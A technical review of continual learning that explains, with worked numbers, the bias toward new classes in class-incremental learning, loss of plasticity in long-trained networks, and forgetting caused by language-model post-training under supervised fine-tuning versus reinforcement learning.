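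One pair of values may also be too simple when there are many groups of classes. *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory* (2021) reports that average scores differ even among groups of old classes, and uses a separate pair for each group.

### Aligning the weights

Zhao and colleagues' method, weight aligning, needs no validation set. After training, it multiplies all the new classes' weights by

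average norm of old classes' weights / average norm of new classes' weights

If the averages are 2.0 and 2.5, the factor is 0.8, which again reduces a logit of 4.5 to 3.6. The norms of individual new classes still differ from one another, which may help the model tell those classes apart.

The table gives the final accuracy on CIFAR-100 in five groups.

| Training method | Without weight aligning | With weight aligning |
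| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| Replay and distillation | 42.9% | 59.2% |

Distillation appeared to help only after weight aligning removed the bias toward new classes. On its own, it reduced confusion between old classes from 1,333 errors to 1,012, but the number of old images assigned to new classes rose from 4,027 to 4,314. The distillation loss compared only the old classes' outputs with those of the previous model, so it added no direct penalty when a new class outscored them all. A developer who tests distillation without correcting the bias could therefore wrongly reject it.

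A class's weight norm doesn't reliably indicate the size of its logit. Large negative weights increase the norm but lower the logit when the features are positive, as they are in many networks. Multiplying a negative logit by 0.8 also raises it, for example from −2 to −1.6. Zhao and colleagues got better results when they kept all the last-layer weights positive during training, which avoids both problems.

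The average norm is also unreliable when only a few classes arrive at once, so *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) proposes applying only part of the correction in such cases. In the example, applying half the correction would multiply the new class's logit by 0.9, giving 4.05, which is still just above the old class's 4.0. Partial alignment lowers the risk of overcorrecting but leaves some errors in place.

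Weight aligning is usually easier to try first than BiC, since it takes one line of arithmetic and leaves every stored image available for training. It was also more accurate in Chen and Chang's 20-group test, at 57.2% compared with 41.7% for BiC. On 1,000 ImageNet classes in ten groups, however, they found almost no difference between the two.

### Classifying by the nearest mean

A nearest-mean classifier averages the features of each class's examples and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average, without using the last layer. Suppose an old class has a mean of (1, 0) and last-layer weights of (1, 0), while a new class has a mean of (0, 1) and weights of (0, 2). An image with features (0.6, 0.4) gets logits of 0.6 and 0.8, so the last layer chooses the new class. But the image is closer to the old class's mean, so the nearest-mean classifier chooses the old class.

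In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) compared the two ways of choosing a class on identically trained networks with 2,000 stored images. They also calculated the means from all the old data to see how much the small sample mattered.

| Dataset and number of groups | Last layer | Nearest mean, stored images | Nearest mean, all old data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
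| CIFAR-100, 5 | 25.5% | 35.2% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 21.0% | 31.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet-100, 5 | 40.5% | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet-100, 10 | 32.4% | 45.0% | 51.2% |

Stored images alone provided at least two-thirds of the possible gain. But the developer has to recalculate the means after every update because training changes the features.

Removing more of the bias does not always give the highest accuracy. Masana and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-100 split into five groups, again with 2,000 stored images. Balanced fine-tuning adds a short final stage of training on equal numbers of examples from every class.

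| Method | Final accuracy | Bias in the confusion matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay only | 40.9% | Clearly towards new classes |
| Nearest mean (iCaRL) | 43.5% | Mostly gone |
| BiC | 45.7% | Slightly towards old classes |
| Balanced fine-tuning (EEIL) | 47.6% | Some towards new classes |

Bias toward the newest classes is only one source of error, and it matters less when the groups of classes are very different. Masana and colleagues trained models on flowers, indoor scenes, birds, cars, aircraft and human actions in turn, and found that methods that corrected the bias had no clear advantage. They attribute most of the remaining errors to inter-task confusion and large changes in the features.

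### Bias without stored examples

Replacing the last layer doesn't always remove the bias. Rypeść, Trzciński and colleagues (2024), in *Task-recency bias strikes back*, studied classifiers that keep no old images. These classifiers store the mean of each class's features and their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. They measure how far an image is from each class mean relative to that class's spread.

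The distance calculation uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, so small variances have a large effect. If an image is 0.1 away from a class's mean in one direction, that direction adds 0.1²/0.01 = 1 to the squared distance when the variance is 0.01, and 100 when it is 0.0001. Rypeść and colleagues found that the features varied in more directions as the network learned more groups. The covariance matrices of early classes therefore had more directions with almost no variance, so images seemed too far from those classes and the classifier favoured recent ones.

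The AdaGauss method adds a loss term that keeps the features varying in every direction. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this reduced the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest from about 120,000 to 84. AdaGauss also trains a small network to convert old features into new ones by running current images through both the previous and the updated model. It then draws 10,000 random points from each old class's stored distribution, converts them, and recalculates the class's mean and covariance.

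Rypeść and colleagues tested AdaGauss on three general image collections, each split into 10 or 20 groups, and on bird and aircraft images split into 5, 10 or 20 groups. Its final accuracy was 0.6 to 5.9 points higher than that of the best earlier method in all 12 tests. On the ImageNet subset split into 10 groups, AdaGauss reached 51.1%, compared with 47.4% for the best earlier method.

Leaving the old means out of date hurt accuracy more than the bias did. On CIFAR-100 in ten groups, the full method scored 46.1%. It scored 24.6% with outdated means, and 40.2% when the usual remedy, a constant added to the variances, replaced the new loss term. Using the nearest mean and ignoring the covariances would avoid this form of the bias, but it scored only 36.4%. A developer who can't store old images should therefore update the means first and then deal with the covariances.

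### The timing of examples

The usual explanation for the bias is that old classes have fewer examples than new ones. Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, argue that timing matters too. They found that among old classes with the same number of stored images, the earlier ones tended to have higher precision (more of the images assigned to the class belonged there) but lower recall (the model found fewer of the class's images). The model chose the earlier classes only when it was very confident.

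Ma and Zhu measure how recently each class appeared by giving it a score. Every example of the class counts +1 and every other example counts −1, with older examples weighted less according to a decay factor λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two examples of class A arrive, followed by two of class B. From newest to oldest, their weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so class A scores −0.5625 and class B scores +0.5625. Ma and Zhu prove that when two classes have equal numbers of examples, the class whose examples come earlier can't have the higher score.

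Temporal-Adjusted Loss uses a version of this score during training. When a class has had few recent examples, the loss reduces how strongly examples of other classes push its logit down. With balanced, evenly mixed data, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

Ma and Zhu added the loss to five existing methods and tested them on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 and the food-photo dataset Food101, with 20 stored images per class. Final accuracy rose in all 25 comparisons, by 0.9 to 8.4 points, with a median of 2.5. Training took about 0.8% longer on average. The largest gain, from 24.4% to 32.8%, was for iCaRL with ImageNet-100 split into ten groups. iCaRL assigns each image to the class whose mean feature vector is nearest, so the loss must have improved the features as well as the last layer.

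The method's accuracy depends on how sharply the loss reduces the downward push. In a test with ordinary replay on CIFAR-100, the best settings raised accuracy from 42.4% to 47.6%, but the sharpest reduction lowered it to 39% or less.

These gains are weaker evidence that timing itself causes the bias. The best λ in that test was 0.995, an effective window of 200 batches. One pass through a group's data takes about 55 batches of 128 images. After ten passes, anything from before the group began has at most about 6% of its original weight, so the scores hardly reflect which old class came first. Much of the gain may therefore come from protecting all the old classes, which have fewer examples than the new ones. The earliest classes could also have lower recall because their features have been through more updates.

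## Keeping the model able to learn

A network that trains for a very long time can lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data, even when nothing is wrong with that data. Retraining from scratch avoids this, but a developer who keeps updating the same weights has to watch for it. The loss can easily go unnoticed because a model that hardly responds to new data looks much like one that is robust to a temporary burst in the data.

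### How early training can hold a model back

A network has lost plasticity if it can no longer fit new training examples as well as a freshly initialized network would after the same number of steps. Primacy bias is a narrower term for the lasting influence of the earliest data.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues studied primacy bias in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from rewards for its own actions (*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, trained it on those points for 100,000 steps, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new data points.

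An agent that performs poorly also collects poor data, which could by itself explain its failure. To test this, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that performed poorly because it had trained too often on each data point, and gave its stored data to a new network. The new network soon learned to perform almost as well as possible, so the data was good enough and the problem lay in the old network's weights.

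A network can also fit all its training data and still do poorly on unseen examples because of the weights it started from. In 2020, Ash and Adams trained image classifiers on part of a dataset before giving them the rest. These "warm-started" networks learned quickly but generalised worse than networks that had all the data from the beginning. This gap doesn't always occur, as Ibrahim and colleagues' updated language models performed very close to models trained from scratch.

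### Thousands of tasks in a row

The most extensive evidence on loss of plasticity comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired up the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, to make a long sequence of two-way tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the network with 250 passes over 1,200 images, then tested it on 200 others. They measured accuracy only on the newest task, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower the score. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network had become worse at learning.

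The deep network's accuracy on early tasks was as high as 88%. By the 2,000th task, it was close to or below that of a linear network at every learning rate shown. The linear network had no hidden layers, and its accuracy could not decline because the researchers reset it for each task. The deep network had therefore lost nearly all the benefit of its extra layers. Some learning rates worked well for two tasks and then failed, while with others accuracy rose before it fell, so a short test could have led to the wrong choice of learning rate.

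In a second experiment, an image classifier learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time and kept training on all the old images. Up to 40 classes, it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same images. By 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than the retrained network's.

The decline also appeared when the task stayed the same. A simulated ant learning to walk on a surface with constant friction improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed on every attempt. Dohare and colleagues point out that researchers usually stop such experiments at 3 million steps, which may be why few had noticed the decline. Forgetting contributed, because the ant lost a good way of walking, and loss of plasticity explains why it could not learn one again.

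### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing a network's gradients. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a slow replacement of the units that contribute least. A unit is one of the small calculations that make up a layer, and the method keeps a utility score for each one:

new utility = λ × old utility + (1 − λ) × |unit's output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

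With λ = 0.99, the score has an effective window of 100 steps. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.1 contributes 0.5 × (|0.2| + |−0.1|) = 0.15. Each training step then goes as follows.

1. Update all the weights by gradient descent as usual.
2. Update every unit's age and utility.
3. Multiply the number of units above a minimum age by a small replacement rate, and add the result to a running count for the layer.
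4. When the count passes 1, choose the eligible unit with the lowest utility. Give it new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero, and subtract 1 from the count.

The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't affect the network's output until training changes them. Its utility also starts at zero, so without the minimum age the program would immediately replace it again. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last hidden layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so the program replaced about one unit in that layer every 200 steps.

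This removed the decline in both image experiments. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, the network's advantage over a new one was mostly speed, since its final accuracy was only slightly higher but it needed 10 passes over the data instead of about 125.

Continual backpropagation does not prevent forgetting, because the utility score reflects only current data. During a burst of 500 steps, a unit that matters only for older inputs would lose more than 99% of its utility, making it a likely candidate for replacement. The program would replace only two or three units in that layer during the burst, at a rate of one every 200 steps, but a longer run of one-sided data would do more damage.

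### What changes inside the network

A new network and an old one differ only in their weights, so researchers have looked for changes that could make the old weights a bad starting point.

| Change | How to observe it | Why it could slow learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inactive units | Count the units that output zero for every example in a sample | No gradient reaches their incoming weights |
| Growing weights | Average the weights' absolute values | The loss becomes harder to lower by gradient descent |
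| Falling effective rank | Measure how many independent directions a layer's outputs vary in | Many units duplicate one another |
| Falling effective learning rate | Compare the size of each step with the size of the weights | Each step changes the model less |

Effective rank is calculated from the shares of the variation that lie in each direction, p₁, p₂ and so on, as exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Two equal directions give an effective rank of 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it is about 1.4. (The shares come from the singular values of the matrix of the layer's outputs.)

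The effective learning rate matters most in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale each layer's values to a standard range. Doubling the weights of such a network can leave its output unchanged, but an update of a given size then has half the relative effect. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) gives the effective rate as η/‖w‖² for gradient descent and η/‖w‖ for optimisers such as Adam, where η is the learning rate the developer sets and ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights triple in size, learning slows to a ninth of its earlier rate with gradient descent and a third with Adam, even if η stays the same.

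Dohare and colleagues observed the first three changes in networks that learned 800 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Up to a quarter of the units died, weights grew, and effective rank fell. But these changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity, because dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made it worse while leaving all three measures about the same.

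### How gradients become trapped

These measures also do not explain why gradient descent fails to repair the network when new data requires it. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, prove that for some sets of weight configurations, every gradient points along the set, so training can move the weights within it but never out of it.

A model can lose some of its ability to learn when units freeze. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, 3x − 5) and every input x is between 0 and 1. The output is always 0, and so is the gradient for the unit's weights, so training on those inputs can't change the unit. It stays frozen until new data activates it. For example, an input of 2 gives an output of 1, and the unit can learn again.

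The other kind consists of cloned units. Suppose a network with two hidden units has to learn max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), so one unit has to respond to x₁ and the other to x₂. If both start with incoming weights of (1, 1) and the same outgoing weight, they produce the same output and receive the same gradient. Each training step then changes them equally, whatever the data, and the network behaves as if it had one hidden unit. Joudaki and colleagues prove that this also holds for larger groups of units, and for momentum and Adam as long as the optimiser starts afresh when the cloning begins.

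They argue that ordinary training pushes networks towards such traps. On a fixed task, compressing features into fewer directions often helps a network generalise, but it also produces near-duplicates that the network carries into later tasks. In their tests of four types of network on 40 successive image tasks, dead or duplicate units became more common as training accuracy fell.

The proofs cover exact clones and fully frozen units. Real networks are usually only close to that state, which makes the "trap" easier to escape. In a simple network of exact clones, a single step with random noise 1% as large as the gradient began to separate them. In vision transformers, a more modern design, the clones separated but did not move far apart.

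### Remedies and their cost

Most remedies weaken the influence of old training, so they can easily weaken useful knowledge too. Few of the experiments measured forgetting, so the last column of this table is mostly inferred from how each method works.

| Remedy | Effect on new learning | Effect on earlier learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resetting the whole network | Restored, but each task starts from nothing | Lost, unless the developer retrains on stored data |
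| Resetting the last layers | Large gains in reinforcement learning | Partly lost, and recovered from stored data |
| Pulling weights towards zero or their initial values | Better, but often incomplete | Fades where current data does not refresh it |
| Shrink and Perturb | Nearly restored with the right amount of noise | Fades, with added noise in every weight |
| Continual backpropagation | Nearly or fully restored | At risk in units that only old inputs use |
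| Normalisation | Mixed results | No direct reason to expect more forgetting |
| Raising the learning rate again | Removes the warm-start penalty in one test | More forgetting |

Resets work well when the developer has kept the data. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the last layer of an agent that played Atari games, and its overall score rose from 0.38 to 0.48. On simulated robots, resets raised the scores of two other methods from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762. Also emptying the store of past experience during resets was very harmful. Large resets are therefore a poor choice for a developer without stored data.

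L2 regularisation is a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, and a variant pulls them towards their initial random values. Both work against elastic weight consolidation, which pulls weights towards the values they had after earlier training. In the walking experiments, L2 regularisation on its own prevented the decline only when it was strong enough to stop the agent finding better ways to walk. Shrink and Perturb, introduced by Ash and Adams, shrinks all the weights and adds a little random noise. It almost eliminated the decline on shuffled digits, but too much noise made the decline much worse.

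The evidence is mixed on whether normalisation helps a network keep learning. Joudaki and colleagues found that normalisation kept more units active and the effective rank higher. In Dohare and colleagues' test on shuffled digits, one form of normalisation helped at first, but accuracy later fell below that of the network without it. Normalisation may keep units active while growing weights reduce the effective learning rate. If so, a developer also needs to control the size of the weights.

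Lyle and colleagues rescale each layer's weights to their original size, so that the effective learning rate follows the schedule the developer set. They then raise the rate when the data changes. They tested the method by training classifiers on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 passes and then on the full set for 70 more. Final accuracy was the same in all three cases. In some Atari games, however, repeatedly raising the rate made training unstable.

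One program detects a change by adding up how far the loss rises above its usual level. A short burst of unusual data also raises the loss, so this trigger could increase the learning rate when the developer would want it low. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a higher rate also increases forgetting. Raising the rate only after checking the new data is safer.

Adam's default settings can also make a burst more harmful. Adam divides a decayed average of the gradients by the square root of a decayed average of their squares. The usual decay factors, 0.9 and 0.999, give effective windows of 10 and 1,000 steps. Suppose a weight's gradients normally have a size of about 1 and cancel out, and a burst then holds the gradient at 100 for ten steps. The first average reaches about 65 and the root of the second about 10, so the weight moves by 6.5 times the learning rate in one step. With both factors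 at 0.99, it moves by about 0.3 times the learning rate. Dohare and colleagues found that setting the factors equal made the simulated ant's decline much less severe but did not prevent it.

### When the data changes gradually

Most of these experiments switch abruptly between unrelated tasks, but real data seldom changes that way. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether the abruptness causes much of the loss of plasticity. In one of their four benchmarks, a network memorised random labels for handwritten digits, and each new task assigned new random labels. In the gradual version, each old label changed gradually to equal probabilities for all the classes, and then to the new label.

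With abrupt changes, training accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 tasks and fell from 100% to random guessing after 50 tasks. Making each change in two steps helped somewhat, and with 50 steps accuracy stayed nearly perfect throughout. A small language model that learned a series of letter codes showed the same pattern. Its accuracy dropped sharply after 12 tasks when the changes were abrupt, but not when each change took 50 steps.

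For the letter codes, Liu and Mou made the change gradual by mixing examples from the old and new tasks, starting with all old examples and ending with all new ones. This is a form of replay, so a developer who has stored old data could use the same method when the real change is sudden, though the model would adapt more slowly.

A network can still lose its ability to learn when the data changes gradually. Dohare and colleagues also tested a network by flipping one binary input at a time, and the error still rose with all six types of unit they tried. For two common types, it reached the level of a linear model. Their network had only five hidden units, so losing one would remove a fifth of its capacity, while Liu and Mou's digit network had 256 per layer. Each flip was also a sudden change, though a small one. Together, the results suggest that slow change considerably delays the loss of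 learning ability, but a small network may still run out of usable units.

### Whether scale removes the problem

Larger networks lose plasticity later, so large language models may never lose it in practice. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting vocabulary embeddings. The models learned eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times with fresh samples.

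After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages, and then discarded the copy. They measured the average height of the loss curve during this training, so a lower value meant faster learning. The two smallest models became slower at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. The 83-million-parameter model got worse only after the seventh. The largest model first improved by more than 1.5%, because knowing other languages helped, then declined.

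From these turning points, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins:

number of tasks = 0.000013 × (number of parameters)^0.8269

Doubling the parameters delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. A model with 1 billion parameters would start to decline after about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of ordinary training.

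For a model with 3 billion parameters, the formula gives about 4.5 trillion tokens. Li and colleagues' longer runs of monthly updates used a tenth as many tokens on a model of the same size. A developer updating a model this way would probably have serious trouble with forgetting long before loss of plasticity became noticeable. However, the estimate extrapolates to a model nearly ten times larger than any in the experiment, and the formula already fitted some of the smaller models poorly.

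Three of the smaller models also got worse at learning Vietnamese when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the decline does not require abrupt switches between languages. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first result after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. Gradual change may therefore delay the decline in language models too. The changes were also much smaller than the collapse in the image experiments, generally a few percent at most for the larger models.

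No internal measure consistently matched the decline. The average weight in the 53-million-parameter model grew while the model was still improving, and in the 106-million-parameter model it shrank for a long period after the decline began. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units were nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse without any further rise in inactive units.

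### The claim that forgetting is curable

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the work on continual backpropagation, is much more optimistic about forgetting than most researchers. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said on a 2026 podcast with Javed, his former student, that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

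Dohare and colleagues showed that replacing little-used units can preserve a network's ability to learn, but they wrote that their method "in its current form does not tackle the forgetting problem". Their ImageNet tasks rarely repeated, so the test could not measure forgetting. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, the network kept training on all the old images, which is full replay.

Dohare and colleagues suggest a plausible extension of the method, a longer-term utility score that would protect units from replacement if they were useful in the past. Gradient descent could still change the weights of protected units, so the method would also need to limit those changes. A convincing test would measure accuracy on old tasks without giving the network any more of their data.

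*Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021) called forgetting a "severe hindrance" and "a poorly understood phenomenon". Sutton may have good reasons to be more confident now, but he also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he and Javed have founded Oak Lab. The lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026).

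### Telling a failure to learn from resistance to a burst

If a model barely changes after an update, it may have lost plasticity, or the developer's safeguards may be limiting the effect of a burst as intended. The developer can usually tell which by training throwaway copies of the model.

The developer should train the first copy on a probe task, a small, carefully checked dataset on something the model has not trained on. They should also train an earlier checkpoint on the same task, with the same learning rate and number of steps, and compare how much each one's loss falls. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing the fall by the starting loss. A drop from 2.0 to 1.5 and a drop from 0.4 to 0.3 then both count as 25%, so a model doesn't appear to learn less just because it started with a lower loss.

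The probe's result also depends on what the model trained on just before it. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' experiment, models learned Vietnamese better after English than after Japanese. A developer should therefore repeat the probe after several updates before concluding that plasticity has fallen.

The second copy should train on the disputed data without replay, caps or penalties on weight changes. The developer then tests it on recent examples from other sources that people have checked.

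| Probe task | Disputed data, safeguards off | Checked recent examples | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learns more slowly than the earlier checkpoint | Learns slowly | Little improvement | Loss of plasticity |
| Learns normally | Learns quickly | Better | A real change that the safeguards are holding back |
| Learns normally | Learns quickly | No better, or worse | A burst that the safeguards are right to resist |
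| Learns normally | Learns slowly | Little improvement | Inconsistent data, or too low a learning rate |

In a language model, the last result may also reflect a tendency to fall back on what it learned in pretraining.

Counting inactive units takes less computation than training copies of the model, but it is much less reliable. Wang, Srinivasa and their co-authors saved many versions of small networks during long training runs and tested how well different measures predicted which of two versions would learn a task faster. On shuffled digits, the share of active units predicted this correctly for only 35% of pairs, worse than guessing. Effective rank was correct for 86%. Their own measure, which combines the strength of the gradient on the new task with its consistency across batches, was correct for 91%, and for 99% on a simpler task.

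That measure could serve as a quick check between full probes. It cannot show whether the model should learn the data, because a burst of similar messages can also produce a strong, consistent gradient. If the probes show a loss of plasticity, the developer can try each remedy on a copy of the model and choose one that restores learning without raising the loss on old held-out examples too much.

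## What further training overrides in a language model

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. A relatively small amount of training at the end can turn a program that continues any text into an assistant that answers questions. For the same reason, a later update can weaken what earlier stages taught, including the behaviour that makes the assistant safe to use.

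### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model holds most of the system's knowledge but may respond to a question by writing more questions. All training after this stage is called post-training.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with good answers from people or from another model. It still learns by predicting the next token, but usually only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many kinds of request, so that the model learns to do what users ask. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and a program or a second model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

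Post-training can override pretraining with far less data, partly because its gradients usually contain no term for the pretraining text and partly because its examples tend to push the model in the same direction. Suppose a base model answers a question directly 1% of the time. The log odds of a direct answer are ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, so raising its probability to 99% takes a change of about 9.2. Nearly every fine-tuning example pushes in that direction, and the model can already write direct answers. Late training can therefore change how a model answers with much less data than it would need to add ten thousand unrelated facts, because each fact needs its own examples.

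### Counting what released models forget

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tested nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model before and after a stage of training. They gave both models in a pair the same questions. They measured forgetting as the share of answers that went from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that went from wrong to right.

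Average accuracy can hide both losses and gains. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before and after further training may have lost 12 correct answers and gained 12 others. Harmon and colleagues point out that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

Many of the tests are multiple choice, so some changes are only luck. With k options, a model that guesses is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right. At accuracy a, its share of lucky answers is therefore (1 − a)/(k − 1). Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of the forgetting that guesses alone would produce:

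(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

In the example, with four options, this is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, which leaves 9% forgetting.

The correction may be too small because it assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. Questions that the model could not answer before training are often ones it still cannot answer. If the same 40% of questions were unknown both times and the model guessed afresh, 40% × ¼ × ¾ = 7.5% would go from right to wrong by luck, and only 4.5% would be real forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found similar trends with a stricter count that used only questions where repeated runs agreed. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

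The tests covered about 100 subjects and skills, including science, logic, language and mathematics. The table shows overall results for some of the pairs, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Training | Resulting model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| More pretraining, on maths | Qwen2.5 Math, 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
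| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7B | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 32B | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ, 32B | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1, 32B | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker2, 32B | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Reasoning, large code dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% |
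| Reasoning, large maths dataset | OpenMath2, 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting below 10% low and forgetting from 10% to 20% moderate, and most of these results fall in those two ranges. But the percentages are shares of all questions, including those the model never answered correctly. After correction for guessing, the 7B Qwen2.5 base model answered about 58.6% of the questions correctly, so it lost about 14% of its correct answers in instruction tuning. OpenMath2 lost more than half of its correct answers.

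Models trained only on maths or code usually forgot more than those trained on a mixture. Larger models generally forgot less. Training on the s1.1 dataset, which has only about 1,000 worked solutions, caused little forgetting but still had a large effect on its own subject. On open-ended maths problems, 32.2% of the 32B model's answers went from wrong to right and 1.4% from right to wrong.

Losses were often largest in the culture category, where they reached 25.3% in Llama 3.1 after instruction tuning. This category contains only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

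Harmon and colleagues also tried to undo forgetting by averaging a model's weights with those from before the training. This helped slightly with one OpenThinker model, whose weights had changed by only 1.8% of their original overall size. With OpenThinker3, whose weights had changed by about 20%, the merged model often repeated words without giving an answer. Averaging is therefore risky when training has changed a model's weights substantially.

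### Why other studies find more forgetting

Studies of continual learning often report much larger losses. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average.

Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of models. A typical continual-learning experiment trains a model on one narrow task after another, often with no protection for earlier abilities. Harmon and colleagues tested released models, many of them trained on broad mixtures of data. Developers also tend to test general ability before a release, so models with the worst forgetting may never have been released.

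The studies also used different tests. Harmon and colleagues mostly measured knowledge and reasoning. They gave base models several worked examples in the prompt to keep an unusual answer format from counting as forgetting. Without those examples, models with extra training on code seemed to forget far more, partly because they put their answers inside code. The fine-tuning study with the 33.2-point loss included tests of abilities such as following instructions and using several languages. In one test, the model must solve a maths problem while meeting an extra condition, such as writing only in lowercase letters. A model that still solves the problem but ignores the condition fails.

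Catastrophic forgetting is therefore avoidable in post-training, but the results for released models don't show that a particular update will avoid it. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task may much more closely resemble the continual-learning experiments.

### Reinforcement learning and distance from the original model

Reinforcement learning (RL) may cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it trains the model on answers the model already tends to give. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3B language model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between gaining new abilities and keeping old ones. RL improved the new ability with hardly any change to old ones, while SFT caused substantial forgetting for similar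 gains.

They explain this by how far the training moves the model's output probabilities. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y))

Here p and q are two sets of probabilities for the possible answers y. The divergence is zero if they are identical and grows the more they differ.

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The original model gives them probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. In an idealised form of RL, training removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B, so the probabilities become 75%, 25% and 0%. If all the demonstrations in SFT happen to use B, the probabilities become 0%, 100% and 0%. Both models now always answer correctly, but the divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 after RL and ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 after SFT.

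Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward finds the correct solution with the smallest such divergence. To test whether divergence predicts forgetting, they trained a small network to recognise clothes and to classify digits as odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different solutions were correct. The divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting about clothes, while changes in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure.

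The proof concerns the divergence of the new model from the old, but the best predictor in the experiment was the divergence of the old model from the new. The direction in the proof did almost as well, accounting for 93% of the variation. In the language models, the best predictor accounted for 71% of the variation, but it is still useful because a developer can calculate it from prompts for the new task without any old data.

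In the digit experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the researchers chose labels that minimized the divergence. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's results. The choice of answers therefore mattered more than the training method.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with RL in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8B parameters. Removing the explicit penalty for moving away from the original model usually made little difference, so they attribute the result to training on the model's own current answers. SFT on answers that the original model wrote before training was not enough, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially and takes less computation than generating them at every step.

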